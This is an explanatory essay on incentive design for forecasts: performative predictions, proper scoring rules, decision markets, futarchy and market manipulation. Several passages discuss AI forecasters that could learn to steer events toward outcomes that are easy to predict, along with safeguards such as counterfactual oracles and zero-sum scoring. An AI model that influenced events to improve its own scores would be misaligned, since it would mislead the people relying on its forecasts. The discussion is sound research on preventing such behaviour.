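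An insider trader has private information about an event but does not cause it. If a team doctor knows that a pitcher's shoulder hurts and bets on a slow pitch, her bet does not change the pitch's speed. Similarly, a pitcher who tells a friend about a slow pitch he had already decided to throw has leaked information, but he manipulates the outcome if he chooses the pitch to suit the bet.

Insider trading may be unfair to other traders, but it gives a sponsor the information they are paying for, because it moves the price toward the probability the event already had. Outcome manipulation can make the price just as accurate, but the sponsor has then helped pay a trader to change the event.

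People who can influence a market's result are often the best informed about it, so excluding them would lose their information. Chakraborty and Das give the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about how a vote will go and can also affect the vote. If the market excluded her, she could still ask a friend to place the bet.

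## Forecasts that change the event by being published

A newspaper that publishes a high chance of a bank run may help cause one, because some readers will withdraw their money. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction. The forecaster only reports a probability, as the model allows, but her report affects the event, and the proof assumes that it cannot. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and most work on scoring rules has kept it.

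### When a published forecast is accurate

Once a forecast p is public, the event has probability f(p). The forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it.

Some events have no fixed point, meaning that no forecast remains accurate once published. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 0.5. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it, every forecast is wrong. Separate forecasts of the wave with distancing and without it could both be right, but using forecasts to choose an action creates other problems.

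In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) recounts how Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, replied in 1954 by using theorems from topology to show that a fixed point must exist if f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the event's probability. In the Covid example, f is not continuous because the officials' response changes abruptly at 0.5.

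### When the accurate forecast pays worst

The bank run example comes from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). In a simple version, publishing a forecast p makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, which rises from 20% at a forecast of 0 to 80% at a forecast of 1. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is 0.5.

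Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected pay is 1 − f(p)[1 − f(p)] − [p − f(p)]². She loses the middle term because the event is hard to predict and the last term because her forecast is inaccurate.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.236 | 0.006 | 0.758 |
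| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Her expected pay simplifies to 0.8 − 0.2p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0.5, the accurate forecast. Her expected loss there is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0 or 1. An extreme forecast adds 0.04 to her expected loss by being inaccurate but subtracts 0.09 by making the event easier to predict.

Weaker influence can also reward misreporting. Suppose f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p, so that the fixed point is 0.3 and an accurate forecast earns 0.79. If she reports 0.2, the chance of a run falls to 0.275 and she earns 0.795. Even by lowering her report only from 0.3 to 0.29, she loses less than 0.0001 from inaccuracy but gains about 0.001 because a run becomes less likely.

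Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness in some situations, even when there is exactly one fixed point. They also show that if f is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that the highest-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between the extremes.

### How large the error can be

The error of the best-paid forecast depends on the forecaster's influence. Let L be the most that the event's probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the best-paid forecast differs from the probability it produces by at most L times the forecast's distance from 0.5, so the error is never more than L/2. In the last example, the bound is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals her error.

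For other smooth rules, the bound is L times the slope of the convex curve that generates the payments, divided by its curvature (the rate at which the slope changes). An exponential curve can make this ratio small. With g(p) = e^(60p), for example, the slope is always one-sixtieth of the curvature. If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the forecaster now does best to report 0.525, which makes the chance of a run 0.515. A designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can bring the two numbers as close together as desired by using a steeper exponential.

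This accuracy requires very uneven payments. Under e^(60p), a small misreport costs the expert about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another. They prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

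With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. The proof uses forecasts that would all have the same expected score if they were accurate, and constructs a case where switching the report from one to another shifts the true probabilities toward a higher-scoring outcome by enough to outweigh the penalty for inaccuracy. When the report's influence is small, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence.

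To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear versions of f and the quadratic rule. They stopped 52 runs that took too long. In the other 948, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, equivalent to putting one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. Large errors are therefore easy to produce in such a model, but because the functions were random, these figures do not measure how often real forecasts go wrong.

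### Optimal and stable forecasts

A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would earn more, taking into account each forecast's effect on the event. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would earn more if the event's probability stayed at the level the published forecast produced. In the bank example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, and the stable forecast is 0.5. Under any strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

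A forecaster can reach a stable forecast by repeatedly publishing the probability that her last forecast produced. If she starts at 0, she next publishes 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and approaches the fixed point of 0.5. She doesn't look for the forecast that would make the event most predictable. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, some ways of training an AI forecaster work similarly, because they adjust each forecast to the observed result without rewarding influence over it, but training methods that compare the total scores of different forecasts favor the optimal forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also model a prediction market, in which prices settle near fixed points if each trader has little weight.

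Perdomo proves that learning algorithms can find forecasts that match the results on average, however people respond, if the forecaster may randomize a little. But in one of his examples, such forecasts stay near 0.5 and have a loss of about 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of only 0.01. He therefore argues that a good forecaster should steer events as well as predict them, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues regard an incentive to steer as undesirable.

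The bank example supports their concern, because the quadratic rule rewards steering toward a run as much as steering away from one. Steering is easier to defend when the score also reflects which result people want, a possibility that Perdomo mentions.

### Audits and fixed pay

An employer might try to deter misreporting by checking the forecaster's work. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models an audit that is more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the event's original probability, meaning the probability before any forecast is published. In his "drift" model, publishing a forecast moves the event's probability part of the way toward that forecast. The function f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p fits this model, with an original probability of 0.3 that moves a quarter of the way toward the forecast p.

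Suppose the chance of getting caught equals the square of the misreport. Without an audit, the forecaster reports 0.2. A penalty of 4.5 raises her best report to 0.29, and a penalty of 49.5 raises it to 0.299. No penalty raises it to the honest 0.3, because the expected penalty for a tiny misreport is smaller than the gain. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper rule unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

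Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster the same amount whatever she reports and whatever happens. She then gains nothing by influencing the event, and only the audit affects her choice. This resembles a salary with a penalty for misconduct. But the auditor must know enough about the original probability to recognize a misreport, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Chan also notes that it is unclear how an audit could penalize an algorithm.

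The audit can also enforce a forecast that becomes wrong once it is published. In Chan's "reversion" model, extreme forecasts push the event's probability toward 0.5, as when a predicted landslide persuades the favorite's supporters to stay home. If a candidate originally has a 0.9 chance of winning, a forecaster who publishes 0.9 passes the audit, but publishing it lowers the chance to 0.644.

### Charging only for inaccuracy

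Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability. They prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot encourage accurate forecasts in general when forecasts affect events, so they let the buyer use several results produced by the same forecast. With two results, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, their formula reduces to a charge of

(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

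If the results are independent, the average charge is [f(p) − p]², the loss from inaccuracy alone. In the bank example, the average charge is now zero for the accurate forecast of 0.5 and 0.04 for a forecast of 0 or 1, so the forecaster now earns the most by being accurate.

The method suits a forecast that applies to many separate cases, such as patients with the same condition. It cannot score a forecast about a single bank, because there is only one result. Adding a similar bank might not help, since a run on one could cause a run on the other.

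### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach rewards the forecaster only when the forecast cannot influence the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls its design a counterfactual oracle, where "oracle" means an AI system that only answers questions, not a blockchain service.

After the system answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. When the answer is hidden, an automated scorer rewards the system under a proper scoring rule once the result is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system receives no reward. The system therefore does best to report what would happen if nobody read its answer, as long as it cannot manipulate the scorer.

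The drawback is that people read a prediction of what would happen if it stayed hidden, when they may want to know what will happen once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the system predicted 6, it earned 7.8. A published prediction would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate. During training, the system's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

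The system also learns only from hidden answers, so hiding fewer of them slows its training. When it hides an answer, its users get none. If they asked a second system the same question, the first might predict their reaction to the second system's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

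Ignoring a forecast's effect on the event can be useful for warnings. People who ask which disasters are likely want to know what will happen unless they act, and they hope the warning will prove false.

### Choosing between accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example has three fixed points. Its formula is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If a newspaper publishes a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the forecast will be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the newspaper's average score is 0.91 for either 10% or 90%, even though the 10% forecast leaves the bank fairly safe and the 90% forecast probably ruins it. If the newspaper may also publish inaccurate forecasts, it gets its highest average score by reporting 100%, which makes the actual chance of a run about 95%.

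Suppose the newspaper publishes 0.9 because it has bet on a run. Its forecast is accurate, but 0.1 would have been just as accurate, and the newspaper chose the one that made its bet likely to win. This is manipulation if the word means influencing an event for private gain, but not if it means misleading people about the event's probability. Chan raises the related difficulty that a forecaster cannot avoid influencing an event if every possible report would change it.

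A newspaper with no such motive can cause the same harm. If it starts at 0.7 and keeps publishing the probability that its last forecast produced, its forecasts approach 0.9, but if it starts at 0.5, they approach 0.1. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank will probably fail or survive, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

If the buyer decides in advance that a run is bad, it can prevent the worse result by applying the earlier rule, 2px − p², to the chance that no run happens. An accurate forecast of a 10% chance of a run then earns 0.81, while an accurate forecast of 90% earns 0.01. But the newspaper can earn slightly more by reporting about 2%, which makes the true chance about 8%, so the bank is safer but the forecast is less accurate.

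## Decision markets and forecasts that select the action

When people will use forecasts to choose an action, they can ask for a separate forecast of each possible action's result. In 1999 Hanson proposed collecting these forecasts with a decision market, a set of markets whose prices forecast the results and help people choose the action.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who must hire one of two developers. She opens one market on whether developer A would finish on time if hired, and another for developer B. When trading ends, she hires the developer with the better forecast and pays the traders in that market according to the result. She cancels the other market and returns everyone's money, since nobody will find out how the other developer would have done.

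The traders in this section are neutral, meaning they care only about their trading profits. Traders who gain from the decision itself have further reasons to mislead. Neutral traders cannot affect the developers' work, but their forecasts determine which developer the manager hires and therefore which forecasts she scores.

### How a neutral trader profits from the worse choice

Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of finishing on time and B has a 0.6 chance. The market for A correctly stands at 0.8, but the market for B stands at 0.3. The last trader knows both chances. Both markets use Hanson's version of the quadratic rule, so she receives her forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score.

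If the trader honestly moves the forecast for B to 0.6, the manager still hires A and cancels the market for B, so she earns nothing. If she also lowers the forecast for A to 0.5, the manager hires B. She then gains 0.33 if B finishes on time and loses 0.27 if he does not, for an expected profit of 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.09. She loses nothing on her false forecast for A, because the manager cancels that market. The project's chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

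The trader could also get B hired by leaving A's forecast alone and raising B's to 0.81. But the manager would then score the exaggerated forecast, and the trader's expected profit would fall to about 0.05. She would earn more by lying about A, whose forecast is not scored because A is not hired.

The lie is riskier for someone who trades earlier, because a later trader who knows the truth could move A from 0.5 back to 0.8, get A hired, and earn 0.09 at the liar's expense.

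Canceling markets can also deny payment to a trader whose information would improve the decision. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company switches to wind and cancels the solar market, so she earns nothing for correcting it. She earns nothing in the wind market either, because she did not change its forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she expects to profit from correcting the solar forecast.

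### Why a different scoring rule does not help

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty a trader's single best choice in a decision market that always takes the action with the best forecast. Paying traders a flat fee would remove their reason to lie, but also their reason to be accurate. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that can give some action zero probability.

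In their proof, the final forecasts will make the manager hire A for certain, and two traders agree about A but disagree about B. Because the manager will never see how B performs, any given set of forecasts has the same expected pay for both traders, so the forecasts that are best for one are also best for the other. But their honest forecasts for B would differ, so honesty cannot be the uniquely best choice for both.

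### Giving every action a chance

To fix this, Chen and colleagues propose choosing the action at random, giving every action a nonzero probability, and dividing the score for the chosen action by that probability. If the manager has a one-in-ten chance of hiring B and does hire him, she multiplies the scores in his market by ten.

To see why this restores honesty, write φ for the probability of taking an action.

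1. A trader's expected pay is the sum, over all actions, of φ × (the expected score of her forecast for that action) ÷ φ.
2. Each φ cancels, which leaves the sum of the expected scores, as if the manager had tried every action and scored every forecast.
3. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecast gives the highest expected score for each action, so honesty also gives the highest sum.

The trader can still influence the decision, but she cannot raise her expected pay by doing so. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. If students know which question he tends to pick, they will neglect the others. But if he might pick any question, and gives more weight to the questions he rarely picks, each student's expected grade is the same as if he had graded every question.

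Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The last trader's options now look like this:

| What she does | Expected profit if the better forecast always wins | Expected profit with random choice and weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moves B from 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Moves B to 0.6 and A from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |

With random choice, the trader loses 0.09 on average by lying about A, which cancels her gain from B. The manager hires A only one time in ten after the lie, but she then loses ten times as much.

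*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tested both methods with simulated traders that learned from their scores. In each round, a decision maker chose between two urns, wanting one that contained mostly red balls. The traders received private clues about the urns and took turns updating the forecasts. With random choice and weighted scores, they quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always chose the urn with the better forecast, the traders learned to manipulate the forecasts, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. We therefore can't infer how often a market will choose badly just from knowing that traders can profit by lying. Simulated traders also may not behave like human ones.

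### What random choice costs

The manager must sometimes hire the developer she believes is worse. With honest forecasts and a one-in-ten chance of hiring B, the project's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, instead of the 0.80 it would be if she always hired A. If she cuts B's chance to one in a hundred, the project's chance of success rises to 0.798.

But the payments become larger and rarer. If B has a one in ten chance of being hired, the trader who corrected his forecast wins 3.3 or loses 2.7 when the manager hires him. At one in a hundred, she wins 33 or loses 27. Her expected profit is still 0.09, and a risk-neutral trader cares only about that, but many people would refuse such a bet. The manager's largest possible bill also grows without limit as the smallest hiring probability approaches zero.

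A manager with a fixed budget can use it to calculate the smallest chance she must give each developer of being hired. Suppose both markets opened at 0.5 and closed at 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. If she hires B and he finishes on time, she owes the traders a total of 0.09 divided by the probability of hiring him. She must therefore give B at least a 9% chance if her budget is 1, or 1.8% if it is 5. She calculates A's minimum in the same way, then gives all the remaining probability to the developer with the better forecast. She can set these probabilities after trading ends, because the traders need to know only that every action will have some chance.

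They also need to believe that she will accept the result of the draw. If it selects B, she has an obvious reason to ignore it and hire A. Chen and colleagues concede that taking this risk is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager, and expect decision markets to need a more believable design before people use them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for a system that would help groups reason and make decisions, still describes using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem, and cites Othman and Sandholm's result as an example.

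Another practical problem is that a trader who loses 27 may not pay. In Wang and Pfeiffer's 2021 design, traders buy shares in advance, so the purchase price covers the most they can lose. A share in B pays only if the manager hires B and he finishes on time. The payout is $1 divided by the probability of hiring him, so if that probability is 0.1, a winning share pays $10. If B also has a 0.6 chance of finishing on time once hired, the share's expected value is 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 = $0.60, the same as an ordinary $1 share in an event with a probability of 0.6.

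Unlike in Hanson's design, buyers do not get their money back if the manager hires A. A trader who pays $0.30 for this share therefore loses her money 94% of the time. Paying in advance protects the manager from traders who default, but she must still choose at random and could owe a large amount. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes the manager's risk to a third party.

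### Paying one expert for a recommendation

The manager can avoid choosing at random by asking a single expert whom to hire and always following the advice. But if she also asks for a forecast and pays him according to its quadratic score, the expert will recommend whichever candidate is easiest to predict. He expects to earn 0.84 if he honestly recommends A, but he could earn 1 by recommending someone who is certain to fail and forecasting the failure.

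The rule 2px − p², which earlier discouraged sabotage, also works here. The expert expects 0.64 (0.8²) for recommending A and 0.36 (0.6²) for recommending B, so he recommends A and reports 0.8. The manager never has to hire B, because she doesn't need the expert's forecast about B to be accurate.

The decision maker learns little else from the expert, which is also a drawback when the rule is used against sabotage. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and its expected value to her. The method also assumes that the expert has no stake in the choice beyond his payment.

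Using several experts is harder, because each may have information that would change the others' advice. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's designs, each expert reports what he privately knows and what he would recommend for every possible combination of the others' information. The manager uses the others' reports to determine which of each expert's recommendations applies, then puts those recommendations to a vote. If the experts start with the same beliefs about how their information is related, each does best by reporting honestly when the others do.

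But the payments cannot generally match what each expert contributes. A prediction market pays nothing, on average, to someone who agrees with the current price. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules, an expert must receive the same expected pay for reporting either of two pieces of evidence that lead him to expect the same value from the project, even if one changes the decision and the other changes nothing. This holds when an expert's information could, in principle, show any of the actions to be the best.

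If one expert has already settled the decision, the manager has more freedom in how to pay another. In one example, the first expert has an even chance of knowing the best action for certain. If he names it, the manager follows his advice and can pay a second expert under the quadratic rule to forecast the full range of results. The second expert cannot change the choice, so he has no reason to favor a predictable action.

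### Forecasting something the manager can always observe

If a manager hires A instead of B, she never sees B's work, so she can't score the forecasts about B and the traders who made them go unpaid. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against a proxy, something observable that correlates with the result. The manager can then always take the action that looks best.

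Suppose the manager privately gives each developer a rough test. Developers who would finish on time pass with probability 2/3, and the others pass with probability 1/3. The traders forecast the test results instead of the project's outcome, and she keeps the results secret until trading ends. A developer's chance of passing is 1/3 plus 1/3 of his chance of finishing on time, so a forecast of 0.6 for A's test implies a 0.8 chance that A would finish on time.

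In these terms, the market for B stands at 0.433 when it should stand at 0.533. A trader who corrects it expects to earn 0.1² = 0.01, whichever developer the manager hires. She would lose money by pushing A's forecast down, because the manager will score that forecast too. Her reward for the correction is only one-ninth of the original 0.09, because the test only weakly predicts the result. The manager can offset this by multiplying all the payments by nine.

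This method assumes that the traders know how the test relates to the project. The test's evidence must also be independent of the traders' evidence, apart from what both reveal about the developer. And the manager must report the results honestly, although she could save money by misreporting them.

A manager with no information of her own could ask one expert for his information and pay him a share of the project's profit, so that he has a reason to help her choose well. The other experts would then forecast his report. She could instead question two experts separately and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on earlier tasks to discourage them from always giving the same answer. Both versions depend on preventing collusion, since an expert whose report is being forecast could tell a friend in the market what he plans to say.

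Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic method with a decision maker who has her own information. The learning agents performed about as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) keeps forecasts for every action and lets the manager always take the best action. Two forecasters, Ann and Bob, both give a forecast for each developer. Each is paid their own score minus the other's, so the payments always add to zero.

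Suppose Ann and Bob both know the true chances, 0.8 and 0.6, and Bob reports them honestly. Whomever the manager hires, Ann's expected pay is then zero if her forecast for that developer is also accurate and negative otherwise, so she gains nothing by steering the manager toward B. The trader in the earlier market profited from B because the forecast she replaced was wrong, whereas an honest rival with the same knowledge leaves no such error to exploit.

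Ann and Bob might still tell the same lie. If both report 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the manager hires B and each receives zero. The manager can give them a reason to abandon the lie by hiring the developer with the highest forecast from either one. If Ann then honestly reports 0.8 for A, the manager hires A, and Ann expects to gain 0.09 from Bob's error.

The forecasters may still be careless about an action that the manager will clearly reject. If B's forecast is too low to affect the choice, neither forecaster earns anything by correcting it. Hudson shows that random choice gives forecasters a reason to be honest about such actions, but the manager does not need it to find the best one. Hudson proves that only this kind of zero-sum competition can make forecasters honest while the manager always takes the best action.

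The main intended use is getting conditional forecasts safely from powerful AI systems. In small experiments, models trained on the zero-sum score did not learn to influence events with their forecasts, even where doing so would have made events easier to predict. This training also removed the behavior from models that had already learned it, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did.

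The argument for Ann's honesty depends on Bob knowing as much as she does. Suppose they agree that A's chance is 0.8, but Bob believes and reports that B's is 0.3, while Ann knows it is 0.6. If she reports honestly, the manager hires A and Ann earns nothing. If she claims 0.81 for B, the manager hires B, the worse developer. On average, Ann's error then costs her about 0.04 and Bob's costs him 0.09, so she expects a profit of about 0.05.

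## Futarchy when traders have a stake in the decision

Futarchy is a form of government that Robin Hanson designed around decision markets. Hanson sums it up in *Futarchy* as voting on values but betting on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would forecast which policies would raise it. One market would forecast welfare if a bill passed, and another if it failed. If the first forecast was higher, the bill would become law. Officials would later measure welfare to settle the market whose condition had come true, and cancel the other.

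In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) works through thirty-three design issues. He argues that people who recommend a policy because statistical studies suggest it will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from a market.

The traders in the previous section cared only about trading profits. Many of the people who know most about a bill would gain or lose if it passed, so they may accept a trading loss to get the decision they want.

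### The price of a decision

Choosing at random and weighting the scores kept traders honest in the hiring example, where A's chance of finishing on time was 0.8, B's was 0.6, and the candidate with the better forecast was hired nine times in ten. But suppose the last trader is a friend of B. If she reports just under 0.7 for A and just over 0.7 for B, she gives up about 0.02 in expected trading profit (0.1² + 0.1²) and raises B's chance of being hired from 0.1 to 0.9. The lie is worthwhile if she values B's getting the job at more than about 0.025. Multiplying all the payments by 100 would raise this threshold to 2.5, but the manager would also pay 100 times as much.

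The same calculation applies to futarchy. Suppose a construction company wants a town to approve a stadium, and must hold the price in the approval market 5% above what the contracts are worth. Other traders sell it contracts worth $200,000 for $210,000, so it expects to lose $10,000. If its purchases secure approval, the company gains overall whenever the stadium is worth more than $10,000 to it.

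Even traders who know that the price is too high can't correct it if they run out of money before the company does.

The company could also push down the other market's forecast, which is for the town's welfare without the stadium. This may be even cheaper, because approval cancels that market, so the company can lose money there only if the stadium is rejected.

### Offsetting an expert's interest

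A buyer who knows what an expert will gain from each decision can cancel that gain. In Boutilier's example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but she has family ties to the hall's owner and receives a small kickback if the mayor chooses the hall.

Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule and chooses the hall if her forecast of rain is at least 0.4. The kickback is worth 0.05, and she believes the chance of rain is 0.3.

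| Her report | Mayor's choice | Expected quadratic pay | Kickback | Total | Total if the mayor deducts 0.05 for choosing the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Park | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | Hall | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Without the deduction, the forecaster exaggerates the chance of rain. Deducting her benefit leaves her no reason to care where the mayor holds the ceremony, so honesty is again her best choice. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for an expert with a known interest is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor can keep his 0.4 threshold secret, because the forecaster needs to know only that he will deduct whatever benefit she gets from his choice.

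An expert with a large stake may refuse to take part. If the kickback is worth 2 and the forecaster expects the mayor to choose the hall without her advice, she keeps 2 by staying silent. If she forecasts, the deduction leaves her with only her score, which is at most 1. To make her willing to take part whatever she believes, the mayor must add a fixed fee of 1.25, because an honest forecast can have an expected score as low as 0.75. With the fee, he pays her 2.04 on average when she honestly reports 0.3 and he chooses the park. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult experts whose stake is small or whose interests match their own, or employees they can require to forecast.

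The mayor may also know the forecaster's interests only roughly. Suppose he can place her benefit from each choice within a range 0.04 wide. If he deducts the midpoint of each range, she can gain at most 0.04 by misreporting. Under the quadratic rule she loses the square of any misreport, so she will never move her report by more than 0.2. If he instead deducts an arbitrary value from each range, his error for each choice can be twice as large, and her largest possible gain doubles to 0.08.

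These errors matter to the mayor only if they change his choice. The forecaster can change it only when her true belief is fairly close to 0.4, where the park and the hall are almost equally good for him. Boutilier suggests making the penalties for misreporting steepest near such thresholds, especially where the wrong choice would do a lot of harm.

A public market can't easily use these deductions. Its operator would need to know what every trader gains from every policy, and traders with a stake have a reason to hide it. Boutilier finds that even when the operator knows everyone's interests, the subsidy needed to keep experts taking part in such a market generally grows in proportion to the number of experts.

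### When the buyer does not know the stakes

If the buyer knows only an upper limit on the experts' interests, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. Wüthrich and colleagues prove this for any decision that depends on the experts' beliefs. Their example is a city that spends more on flood barriers when experts forecast a higher chance of extreme weather.

Suppose the city spends $10 million times one expert's forecast, and pays him $1 million times his quadratic score. He owns shares in a construction company and gains one cent for every dollar the city spends. If he raises his forecast by 0.05, his expected pay falls by $2,500 (0.05² × $1 million), but the city spends an extra $500,000, which earns him $5,000. No other misreport is more profitable for him. If the city doubles his pay, he exaggerates by only 0.025, and the extra spending falls to $250,000. However much the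 city raises his pay, the extra spending never reaches zero, because the penalty for a small enough exaggeration is always less than the gain.

In general, the unavoidable distortion is at least proportional to the experts' combined interests divided by the budget, and it grows with how strongly the decision responds to the forecasts. If the city's spending were twice as responsive, the expert would exaggerate twice as much and the city would react twice as strongly to each exaggeration, so the distortion would quadruple. Consulting more experts reduces the distortion if their combined interests stay the same, but each expert then earns less for careful work. Wüthrich and colleagues design a payment rule that comes close to the smallest possible distortion for a family of decision rules. Like Boutilier's suggestion, it rewards accuracy most where the decision is most sensitive to the forecasts.

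The city can prevent bribery completely if its budget for paying the expert is large enough, at least in the model. Suppose the expert owns no shares, but the construction company offers him a commission on everything the city spends. The company would have to pay it even on money the city would have spent after an honest forecast. If that forecast is 0.3 and the city's budget for the expert is $1 million, no commission is worthwhile for the company unless it earns more than six cents per dollar the city spends. A bribe paid only on the additional spending would be cheaper, but the company would need to know what the honest forecast would have been.

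### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson's defense of futarchy starts from the fact that a manipulator's losses are other traders' profits. In the stadium example, the traders who sell to the construction company expect to gain $10,000. If it costs $8,000 to research the stadium's effect on the town, they can now profit by doing so, though they might not have without the company's purchases. The additional research could make the price more accurate than if the company had not traded.

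*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) develops this argument in a model where a manipulator wants the price to be close to a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and allow for it. Suppose they expect the manipulator to add 5 cents to the price, so they subtract 5 cents when they interpret it. If he adds 8 cents, the price ends up 3 cents too high, and if he adds 2, it ends up 3 cents too low. The average target therefore has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy on average, because the manipulator's unpredictable trades make it more profitable to be well informed.

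*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains why this seems paradoxical. If everyone else's trades stay the same, a manipulator who buys more raises the price. But when others expect manipulation, they trade differently and more informed traders enter the market.

This argument concerns the average error over many markets. A company that wants one stadium needs to succeed only once, and it will if the other traders underestimate how much it is willing to lose. If they overestimate this, the town may reject a stadium it should have built. The two errors cancel out in the average price, but both still lead to bad decisions.

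The laboratory results are mixed. According to the *Overcoming Bias* post, laboratory experiments had confirmed that manipulators do not reduce accuracy. The best-known example is Hanson, Oprea and David Porter's 2006 experimental markets. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues studied a situation closer to futarchy, where uninformed observers made forecasts using only the market's prices. When some traders had a stake in those forecasts, they tried to manipulate the prices.

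Porter also worked on an experiment that had the opposite result. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that determined, well-funded manipulators could stop a market from producing informative prices and could mislead people who relied on those prices. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, so a decision maker who looked only at the latest price would be especially likely to be misled.

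### Whether other traders correct the price

Hanson's defense works only if other traders have enough money to trade against the manipulator, suspect that someone is manipulating the price, and have time to respond before the decision.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examine the role of money with a computer simulation of an election market. They add one large trader, whose estimate is always too high, to a group of 100 well-informed traders. In their simplified equations, traders buy or sell in proportion to their budgets and to how far the price is from their own estimates. The price therefore settles at the average estimate, weighted by budget, which gives

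error in the price = large trader's share of the money × error in his estimate

A trader who has 40% of the money and values the contract 10 cents too high keeps the price 4 cents too high. In a simulation by Smart and colleagues, a large trader needs roughly this share, about 67 times the average budget of the others, to cause a meaningful error. This threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, and it would be lower for a decision between two almost equally good policies, where a 1-cent error could change the result.

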